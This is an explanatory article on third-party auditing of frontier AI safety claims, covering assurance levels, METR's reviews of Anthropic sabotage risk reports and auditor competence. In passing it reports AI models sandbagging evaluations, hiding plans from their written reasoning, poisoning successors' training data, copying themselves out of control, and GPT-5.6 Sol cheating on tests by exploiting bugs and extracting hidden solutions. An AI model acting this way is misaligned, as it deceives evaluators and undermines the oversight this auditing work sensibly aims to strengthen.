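# Qualified assurance providers and the independent verification of AI safety claims

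## What independent verification of an AI safety claim involves

Independent verification of an AI safety claim means that a body outside an AI company checks a statement the company has made about its models, its safeguards or its own conduct. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make these statements mostly in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. A company may state there that a model lacks some dangerous ability, or that the company followed its own safety policy before release. These statements count as safety claims because they could be false and someone with enough access could find that out. Few outsiders have that access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside testers worked with the same public access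 as an ordinary user.

Independent verification is much older in other industries than in AI. Outside accountants audit company accounts, and independent laboratories test vacuum cleaner batteries. Most of the vocabulary of verification comes from accounting and product testing, and people who write about AI often use it loosely.

### Five elements and one example

Accountants call this kind of work an assurance engagement. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for engagements that cover anything other than past financial accounts, and it is available in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). Under its definition, a practitioner gathers enough good evidence to sign a conclusion that makes other people more confident in how something was measured against criteria.

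Independent verification of an AI safety claim requires the claim itself, criteria to judge it against, evidence, an assurer (the outside body that signs the conclusion, or opinion) and a user who will rely on that opinion. ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, counts the parties as one element and the written report as another, but its list covers much the same things.

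A developer might claim that "this model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon", and it would be responsible for that claim. Real claims tend to be weaker. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged the model's "uplift" (the ability a person gains by using it) to be limited for people who otherwise could not develop such weapons, and added that it was uncertain. Before starting work, an assurer has to establish whether the developer is claiming that uplift is limited or that there is none.

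Nobody could check the example without criteria that set out how to measure "novice" and "meaningful". Suppose the developer and the assurer agree that people without laboratory training who use the model for two days must score no more than ten percentage points higher than similar people with only the internet, on a marking scheme that experts wrote. The claim then fails if the gap is larger. ICAEW's *The five elements* lists the characteristics of suitable criteria as relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability, and the invented test could lack several of them. It is incomplete if the marking scheme covers only the early steps towards a weapon, and it is not neutral if the developer picked ten points after seeing the scores. If the criteria are simply the company's own policy, a favourable opinion means only that the company followed that policy.

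The most direct source of evidence is an uplift trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. As of July 2025, the institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

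ISAE 3000 separates the quantity of evidence (its sufficiency) from its quality (its appropriateness). A trial with nine people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5% significance level, only if the group averages are about 1.4 standard deviations apart, which is a very large effect. The model could therefore still be giving a fair amount of help even if a trial of this size found no difference. Quality is a separate problem, because producing a written plan doesn't show that someone could build a weapon. Developers therefore add other tests. One of Anthropic's system cards lists long-form virology tasks, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and expert red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour), some of it with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

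In an attestation engagement under ISAE 3000, the developer runs the trial and the assurer checks the result for material misstatement. The assurer can instead run the trial itself, in a direct engagement. This lets it control who takes part and how hard they try, but requires people who know virology as well as auditing.

The user of the opinion might be an insurer, a corporate customer, or a government deciding how to treat a release. ICAEW requires at least one user other than the party responsible for the claim, but it accepts a company's own board as that user when management is the responsible party. So a developer could commission a proper assurance report that no outsider reads.

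### What the assurer has to check

The words "this model" in the example are ambiguous because a developer keeps many versions at once: snapshots from different points in training, variants for particular customers, internal research models, and staff tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the best-behaved system and readers take the result as a verdict on all of them. An opinion on the example should therefore name an exact version and apply only to that version.

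Verification also involves checking how much effort went into drawing out the model's abilities. A model may do badly on a biology test because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't draw it out. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered, so developers also test a "helpful-only" version, one without the training to refuse. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported results for both versions on a test of running political influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run a campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused, so only the helpful-only result is evidence of what the model can do.

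Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of how it looked for this. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests, covering two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only snapshot. It had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy or half-hearted answers. Anthropic called the check lightweight. An assurer would want to repeat it with a grader from outside the company, and to know how many attempts, what tools and how much expert prompting the testers used.

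The meaning of the claim also depends on the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two configurations. Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so the example claim could be true of Fable and false of Mythos. In June 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for their predecessors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic put the model below its threshold for help with novel weapons, but thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also described the threshold judgement as much less clear than for earlier models.

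The claim that a model cannot help with a harmful task needs different evidence from the claim that filters will stop it from helping. To test the claim about filters, the assurer tries to get past them. The assurer must also examine the company's security, because someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without the filters.

Finally, the system tested has to match the system in use. Developers can change a system's behaviour without changing the underlying model, by rewriting its standing instructions, loosening a filter, adding a search tool or routing some users to another model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and point out that it can make a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want every audit finding to state its conditions explicitly and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They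 also propose statistical "signatures" of a model's output, which would let an auditor confirm that the public is using the model that the auditor examined. This check belongs to the second of their four AI Assurance Levels, which rank how much confidence an audit can give.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The uplift trial is one. An audit is a systematic check of claims and practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a signed opinion. The auditor may use evaluations as evidence, but also reads records, interviews staff and asks whether the evaluations happened as described. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, adds a condition that AI companies could easily neglect: the requirements must be in place before the audit begins. (Brundage and colleagues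 use "evaluation" more widely, for any analysis of a system or of the organisation behind it.)

Certification is an outside body's formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. Nobody could certify the bioweapon claim without a standard that set the threshold and the test. Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition that the assurer is competent, impartial and consistent. In Britain that higher body is UKAS, the national accreditation service, as the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explains.

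ISO/IEC also separates verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. The example claim, that the model "gives a novice no meaningful help", involves both. An assurer can verify that participants in a trial gained little from the model, but the claim also covers everyone who will use it next year, and an assurer can at most confirm that this part is plausible.

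The other distinction is who does the checking. A first-party check comes from the company that provides the product. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a large customer. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. ISO/IEC still classes a consultant's work as first-party if the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control. Deloitte's grading therefore does not by itself make Anthropic's trial a third-party check; whether it was one depends on who controlled the work. ISO/IEC gives regulators that enforce consumer protection law as an example of second parties, since they represent the users' interest, but in AI policy most people call a government tester a third party.

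### Why publishing more is not enough

Making developers publish everything relevant for anyone to check would be cheaper than using assurance providers, but Brundage and colleagues argue that disclosure alone is not enough to verify safety claims. They still favour more disclosure than companies now offer.

Part of the reason is confidentiality. A full account of the uplift trial would include the marking scheme, which amounts to a list of the steps towards a weapon, and the transcripts in which the model helped most. Developers already withhold details of how they think an attacker would pursue one. Some systems never reach the public, because companies use them only internally or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails. The case for confidentiality is very strong for biology and weaker for a claim such as "we followed our own policy", where secrecy mostly protects commercial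 information and sometimes spares the company embarrassment.

Publication also leaves the public to interpret the evidence. Few people could read a hundred pages of virology answers and tell whether the errors would stop a novice. An assurer can hire a virologist to make that judgement and state who made it.

The remaining objection is that companies should not check their own safety claims. Their managers want to release products quickly and also decide how much caution is enough. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early, as well as groupthink, which can affect even an honest team. As evidence that outsiders help, they cite pre-release tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by CAISI, which found safety problems that the developers then fixed. They also cite research from several industries showing that audits make a company's statements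 more credible to outsiders. This is much weaker evidence, because an audit can raise trust in a claim without making it any truer. Investors in Enron and Wirecard, for example, relied on audited accounts that turned out to be false.

### Government testers or private ones

Both institutes that found those problems are government bodies, which raises the question of whether the state should do all of this work. A public tester does not depend on fees from the company it examines. It can use classified knowledge of weapons, and a legislature can give it the power to demand access that a private firm has to negotiate for.

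Brundage and colleagues reply that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep pace with new models, while private auditors can pay more and expand faster. They also worry that an agency with sole authority to judge AI companies could open investigations for political reasons. They still want governments to set minimum requirements for independence and competence, accredit or supervise the auditors, and punish negligent work, roughly as they do for financial audits.

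The argument about hiring is less convincing than it looks. By the paper's own account, some of the deepest access outsiders have had, including to models' written reasoning and to internal documents, came in collaborations with government institutes. Several of its 48 authors also work for organisations that test models or could win audit work, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. This is a reason to want the case from someone else too, though it does not make them wrong. A government tester looks like the better choice for the bioweapon claim, because the knowledge is sensitive and there are few leading models. Private providers have the advantage in checking security, internal decisions and every major release across a whole industry, because that would take far more people.

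### Where the idea came from

Researchers were auditing algorithms for bias in decisions about people before anyone proposed auditing frontier models (those at or near the current limit of ability). Brundage and colleagues build on that work, including surveys of the field and methods for internal company audits. Outsiders later began testing frontier models, mostly to find out what the models could do. By 2025, some of this testing had moved closer to auditing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels.

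Their paper appeared in January 2026 with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of frontier developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Under this definition, auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information for both tasks, which separates the proposal from most earlier testing. Miles Brundage, who co-founded AVERI, had spent seven years at OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he traces the idea to an earlier paper in which he and others proposed third-party auditing to make AI development more trustworthy.

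Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million when it launched. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for AI, and some current and former employees of frontier developers, though no executives. The institute plans a few pilot audits but does not want to become an audit firm. Brundage told Kahn that existing accounting and testing firms could take on the work, or start-ups would.

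## Levels of assurance and what they cost

Two assurers can check the same safety claim and sign opinions of very different strength. One may have tested the model for three weeks through the interface customers use, while the other spent a year inside the company. Assurance levels are meant to let readers tell these opinions apart. Accountants use two levels, and Brundage and colleagues propose four for frontier AI.

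### Limited and reasonable assurance

Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner can offer either reasonable or limited assurance. In the text published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, the aim of a reasonable assurance engagement is to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The practitioner can then word the conclusion positively, as in "in our opinion, the company's statement is fair". A limited assurance engagement leaves a higher risk, so the practitioner words the conclusion negatively, as in "nothing has come to our attention that makes us think the statement is wrong". The standard does not assign a percentage to either level.

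Accountants already give assurance opinions on subjects well outside finance. *Illustrative auditor's report on selected key performance indicators*, from South Africa's audit regulator (IRBA), is a template for a reasonable assurance opinion on figures in a company's sustainability report. The auditor judges those figures against the company's own criteria.

The two kinds of engagement also require different amounts of work. A developer might claim, based on an uplift trial, that its model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. For limited assurance, the assurer might read the trial's protocol, question the staff who ran it and check that the reported scores are plausible. For reasonable assurance, it would also regrade a sample of the participants' plans, compare the scores with the original records and confirm from the logs which version of the model participants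 used.

A statement that "nothing has come to our attention" is only as strong as the search behind it. Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem in penetration testing, where a company hires experts to attack its own computer systems. If the testers break in quickly, the defences are weak, but a government's hackers might still succeed where the testers fail. Likewise, if an assurer tries for three weeks to get past a model's biology filters and can't, a more capable attacker might still do so.

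### The four AI Assurance Levels

The auditor spends longer, sees more and takes less on trust as the level rises from AAL-1 to AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues modelled AAL-4, which has no counterpart in accounting, on the verification of arms control treaties, because they think the United States and China may one day need to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

| Level | Duration | Access, added to that of the level below | Who may audit | Authors' readiness date | Rough cost |
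|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API; the model's written reasoning; filters that the auditor can switch off; some internal documents | One organisation or a small team | Already possible | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of model internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of safety decisions; staff across departments | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
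| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full; training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Several accredited auditors, whom the auditee does not pay | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections of buildings | Accredited auditors, probably with a government | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

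The bioweapon claim shows what an auditor could sign at each level. At AAL-1 the auditor runs its own private biology tests, does some red teaming, reads the documents it receives and interviews a few key staff about who is responsible for what. It can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard methods, basic failures in the safeguards and glaring gaps between the company's policy and its paperwork. It would miss abilities that only expert prompting brings out and anything the company chose to hide. Its opinion might read, "In three weeks of testing this version, we found no evidence that it gives novices meaningful help." This opinion uses the accountants' negative wording and covers one version of one model.

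At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests to see whether they went as described. It uses some access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and it confirms that the public is using the version it examined. It also interviews people across the company about how they make decisions, which may differ from the written policy. This is enough to catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results. The auditor can now word its opinion positively: "We reproduced a sample of the company's biology tests and confirmed that it applied its release rules to this model." It is still assuming that its samples were representative and that nobody was deceiving it, so it would miss a secret training run.

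AAL-3 extends the claim to the whole company. The auditor monitors training and deployment continuously and reviews major decisions as managers make them. It also checks the company's use of computing power against its records, because a large undisclosed training run would leave a gap in them. The auditor could then write: "No model that this company has trained above the agreed size, including those it uses only internally, gives novices meaningful help." This opinion holds only if the monitoring equipment works and at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

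An AAL-4 auditor could add "even if the company tried to deceive us". To support that claim, several unconnected teams would work separately, make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The remaining risk is an evasion technique that nobody has thought of, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 auditors mainly add protection against being misled by the company. This does little to address the other weakness of the bioweapon claim, which is the science. A small uplift trial can miss just as much even if an AAL-4 auditor watches all of it. Brundage and colleagues require auditors to check that tests measure what they are supposed to measure, but their four levels rank access and trust, so a high level does not guarantee a precise measurement.

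### The cost estimates

Brundage and colleagues call their prices loose estimates "with very high uncertainty", so they are best treated as orders of magnitude. They expect automation to lower costs, but they also expect auditors to spend more on computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving.

The estimates for AAL-1 and AAL-2 cover a single engagement, while those for AAL-3 and AAL-4 cover a year. A developer that released six major models in a year and bought a separate AAL-1 audit for each would pay between $1.8 million and $3.6 million, close to the "several million" for continuous oversight at AAL-3. Repeat audits would probably cost less than the first, but a company that releases often may still save little by choosing the cheapest level.

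The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It suggests that a company could count as leading if in the past year it produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

### METR's review of a sabotage report

The paper's example of AAL-1 work is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's report covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company's control.

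METR worked on the review from 20 August to 28 October 2025. It read the unredacted report, a draft of a parallel review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. It also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. The answers are company attestations (formal statements of fact by the auditee), and METR could not publish them.

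One of the answers turned out to be wrong. Developers check a model's written reasoning for bad intentions, but this check is less useful if training has penalised the model for what it writes there, because the model may learn to leave out a plan that it still follows. Anthropic first told METR that there had been a negligible amount of this training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is good evidence that an outside reviewer can catch an honest mistake even at the lowest level of assurance, but the correction depended on Anthropic looking again and reporting what it found.

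METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appears in its written reasoning and that Anthropic's tests would not have revealed. METR thought this unlikely, largely because the model was not very capable.

METR disclosed the limits of its review. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched, but had spoken to only one by publication. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic also had the right to check the text for confidential information before publication, though it made no changes.

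METR used the positive wording in its conclusion, agreeing that the risk is low. An accountant who had interviewed one employee and taken important figures on trust could probably write only that nothing had come to light to suggest otherwise. METR did not present its work as an ISAE 3000 engagement, and it explained its reasoning at length, so careful readers can judge for themselves. But someone who reads only the summary could take the conclusion for a stronger opinion than an AAL-1 review can support.

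### Whether anyone has reached AAL-2

In January 2026, AAL-1 roughly matched what outside testers were already doing, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The date Brundage and colleagues gave for AAL-2 has passed, and it is unclear whether anyone has met its full definition.

METR's later work looks closer to AAL-1. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could also use its own measurements of the model. But it finished within weeks of receiving the first version, and the non-public evidence it lists does not include the training logs, decision records or interviews across departments that AAL-2 requires. The embedded assessments at OpenAI,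 in which outside staff work inside the company, are more likely to qualify as AAL-2. A strict reading of AAL-2 would exclude almost all assessments, since it requires accredited auditors and the same paper recommends that the field set up a programme to accredit them.

The 2026 review is still a useful sign of how much harder the job has become. METR again agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. In 2025 it rated 16 claims, marking 14 "agree" and two "mostly agree". In 2026 it rated 15, marking 10 "agree", four "mostly agree" and one "uncertain". It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR also objected that the main evidence for a limit on the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's employees. It said it would have been less confident if the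 public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence isn't available before a release, when an opinion would be most useful.

### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can be right about what it examined while its readers still get the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

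Portfolio blindness is the mistake of judging a company by its safest system. An insurer would make this mistake if it judged a developer by a sound opinion on its public chatbot when the developer also had a version with looser safeguards running in a customer's own data centre.

A finding goes out of date when the developer changes the system around the model, which is called configuration drift. A finding misleads readers in the same way if the auditor tested a set-up that never matched the real one.

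Parts that are safe individually may also be unsafe together. A model might refuse to plan a weapon but answer twenty harmless-looking questions in twenty separate chats, and a determined user, or a program that breaks large tasks into small ones, could combine the answers. An auditor who tested each chat alone would find nothing wrong. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the overall risk low. In both cases the auditor has to test the assembled system under realistic conditions.

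The last error concerns security. A company may protect its public service well by checking users and monitoring closely for abuse, yet leave the servers that hold the model's weights more exposed to theft, which would make those protections irrelevant. Brundage and colleagues point out that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies, citing a report of a hacker who stole secrets from OpenAI and the arrest of a man accused of taking AI trade secrets from Google.

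An AAL-1 auditor knowingly accepts the risk of most of these errors, because it examines one system for a short time. This is the paper's main argument for auditing whole companies, and it is a good one for claims about a company's overall risk. For the narrower claim that a named version of a model cannot do something, an audit of that version may be all the user needs, provided the auditor states clearly what the opinion does not cover.

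### When an opinion lapses

An opinion lapses when the developer changes the model or its safeguards, because the tests were run on a system that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues want each opinion to define in advance which kinds of change would require a new check. After such a change, a reviewer would flag or downgrade the opinion until someone completes that check.

Assurance providers would check different things at different intervals. A company's management and safety culture change slowly, so an in-depth review once or twice a year may be enough. A new release or a serious incident would prompt its own review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the model's day-to-day behaviour. Other industries already have versions of this. An aviation company, for example, must apply to amend its approval when its organisation or activities change so much that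 it no longer meets the requirements.

Financial auditors have conventions for how large an error must be before it matters, but there is no agreed equivalent for changes in an AI model's abilities. An opinion can also be out of date before anyone signs it, because providers sometimes change models without announcing it. Evaluators have seen providers update a model halfway through an evaluation, which makes the earlier results useless, or swap in a weaker version when their servers were busy.

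METR ties its opinions to named models and documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and METR says it does not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2026) also published separate versions of its Opus 4.6 sabotage review for two drafts of Anthropic's report, and promised another if changes to the public text affected its opinions.

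An opinion can sometimes remain valid when a new model is released. Anthropic's sabotage reports define which future models their arguments would also cover, and METR assessed that extension too. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to be unlikely to have developed dangerous goals, but METR replied that the changes in scale and training were plausibly large enough to prevent strong reassurance from the older model's behaviour. METR also proposed that the opinion should hold only if no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because the model might have more opportunity for sabotage there under weaker safeguards. If Anthropic and its auditor adopted that condition, the opinion could lapse because a customer changed its plans, even if the model stayed the same.

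### Would two assurers agree?

The levels are only useful if the opinion depends mainly on the evidence. If two competent assurers with the same access would often disagree, an AAL-2 opinion depends as much on who signed it as on the model. It is unclear whether anyone has measured how often such assurers disagree about AI safety claims.

Anthropic published two reviews of its 2025 sabotage report, one by METR and one by its own internal team. They don't work as a natural test, because METR received a draft of the internal review near the start of its work and so did not form its view separately. The internal team also works for the company whose claims it was reviewing.

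A proper test would give the same file to two or more teams that had no contact with each other, and compare their ratings claim by claim. A high rate of agreement would prove little unless the file included some claims that should fail. In METR's 2025 review, for example, 14 of 16 ratings were "agree". If two assurers each gave out 14 "agree" ratings and two "mostly agree" ratings at random, they would still match on about 78% of the claims on average. The organisers could plant a few claims that should fail, for instance by altering test results, and see which teams noticed.

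There is some reason to expect review teams to disagree. METR changed its opinion a good deal as it received more material. An earlier draft of its 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. In 2026, METR downgraded or dropped some objections after Anthropic answered its questions privately. These were sensible reasons for METR to change its mind, but another team might have asked different questions and ended up with different objections. Standard procedures would reduce this variation, but Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to choose their own methods, which will preserve some of it.

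### What the public expects

Financial auditors promise only reasonable assurance, but many people believe an audit guarantees the absence of fraud. Auditors call this the expectation gap and have long struggled with it. Brundage and colleagues say that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They think an AI audit should either openly exclude some kinds of deception from its scope or obtain the unusually deep access needed to find them.

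The gap is already appearing in AI. In September 2026, California's governor signed laws to set standards for independent AI auditors and create a register of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote the standards law, as saying that evaluation will hold companies accountable so that they "create safe products" and do not release things that cause havoc in banking or infrastructure. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the new auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison describes the job fairly, but it also extends the public's exaggerated idea of what accountants do to AI auditors.

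People who test models are much more modest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the AAL paper, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. So the public may overestimate an AI audit even when there is no fraud, because an honest company and a diligent auditor can both be wrong about what a model will do once millions of people use it.

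Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, its assurance level and the reasoning behind its conclusions, and they hope this clarity will help. It would be useful to an insurer or a regulator who reads the report, but it is less likely to change what everyone else believes. Accountants already describe the limits of their work in their reports (the South African template has a section on the auditor's responsibility), yet the expectation gap has persisted.

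## Who is competent to attest to AI safety

An honest auditor with plenty of access can still sign a wrong opinion because it doesn't know how to investigate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialist knowledge in areas such as biological weapons, a combination few organisations have.

### Four kinds of competence

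The work divides roughly into measuring models, understanding the hazard, checking information security, and audit practice.

Evaluators must get a model to show what it can do and then interpret the score, which can be the harder job. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considered none of the figures reliable, but a less experienced tester might have published one of them.

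Someone who is good at testing models may know nothing about virology. Checking the claim that a model gives a novice no meaningful help with a biological weapon requires judging whether a mistake in a plan would end the project or delay it by a week. Likewise, a hacker is needed to judge whether an attack that worked in a test would work on a defended network. Some evaluators specialise in one hazard. SecureBio, for example, is a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology.

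Information security specialists check who can reach a model's weights and whether an intruder could alter the logs. AI adds less familiar problems, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupt examples in the training data. If a developer has separately hired an ordinary security firm, Brundage and colleagues want the AI auditor to see that firm's findings, so that neither assumes the other has covered these problems.

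Audit practice includes choosing which records to read, interviewing staff and keeping a file that another auditor could follow. It is probably the part of an assurance provider's competence that AI researchers are least likely to have learnt. Researchers usually work with data from their own experiments, while auditors work with records kept by people with a stake in the result. Interviews help auditors notice what those records leave out. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

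### What each kind of assurer can attest to

The ratings below are rough judgements based on the usual work of each kind of body. Individual organisations will differ.

| Kind of assurer | Measuring models | The hazard | Information security | Audit practice | What it can soundly attest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce) | Strong | Strong on models that act against their developers; otherwise varies | Limited | Developing | What a named model did in stated tests; whether a developer's evidence supports its claim |
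| Government institutes (UK AISI, US CAISI) | Strong | Strong, with possible access to classified knowledge | Fairly strong | Developing | Dangerous abilities in sensitive fields; whether safeguards withstood a stated attack |
| Accounting and consulting firms | Weak without outside help | Weak | Fair | Strong | Whether a company followed its own policy; whether its records support its figures |
| Certification and testing bodies | Limited | Strong for familiar products | Strong where a standard exists | Strong | Whether a system or organisation meets a published standard |
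| Penetration testers | Limited | Strong in cyber | Strong | Fair | Whether they got in, by which routes and on which dates |
| Academics | Strong | Strong in their own fields | Varies | Weak | Whether a test measures what its makers think it measures |

Specialist evaluators have the most experience working with frontier developers on these questions. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations in partnership with developers from early 2025 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In November 2026, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by four such groups, each on a different subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. They will look for this in training,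 in evaluations and in OpenAI's internal use of the models, and ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. The review could establish whether the tests are good, which is a different question from whether the models are honest.

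The other two are METR and Goodfire, a laboratory that studies the internal workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will help debug and align models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its work is therefore closer to consulting than to assurance, even though it will publish its findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls all four firms credible partners but thinks OpenAI has given them less access than it promised.

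Government institutes do similar testing and are better placed to do it when the hazard is secret. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of developers, OpenAI named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers of its o3 model. Government institutes are less well placed to do the rest of an audit, which needs far more staff.

An accounting or consulting firm could competently attest that Anthropic ran every test its policy requires before a release. Without specialists, it could not judge whether those tests would have revealed a dangerous ability. NPR reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for the field's first embedded evaluation partnership, announced in September 2026.

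Certification bodies already do useful work on information security, where certified organisations must maintain their controls and correct weaknesses. They can offer little assurance yet about what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues say that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI, so somebody would need to write a standard before a body like UL Solutions could certify against it.

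Academics are most useful as critics of the tests. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a paper by Kapoor and colleagues, who argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do in use, because they favour tasks that a computer can mark. They propose setting long, messy tasks and reading the logs instead. In their first study, an AI agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development. A benchmark that marked only the code would have ignored most of the expense. Academics could tell a regulator that a test is poor, but most have neither the access nor the staff to sign an opinion on a company.

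### A lead auditor and its subcontractors

Brundage and colleagues expect subcontracting to be common in the near to medium term. A lead auditor would hire specialists, coordinate their work and take responsibility for the whole audit's scope, conclusions and report. A large professional services firm might lead the audit and bring in an AI evaluator, or the two might form a consortium.

An audit divided among specialists can go wrong even if each of them does good work. Suppose an accounting firm leads an audit of the bioweapon claim. It hires an evaluator to run a trial, a virologist to mark the plans and a security firm to attack the filters. The evaluator reports that the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect, the virologist that the marking scheme covered only the early steps, and the security firm that it tested only the public service. The lead auditor doesn't know enough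 to see how much these caveats matter, and writes that specialists found that the model gave no meaningful help and that its safeguards were effective. Each specialist can truthfully say that its own part was sound, and the lead can say that it relied on experts. A lead auditor needs a senior person who can tell when a specialist's caveat undermines the conclusion, even if the firm couldn't run the trial itself.

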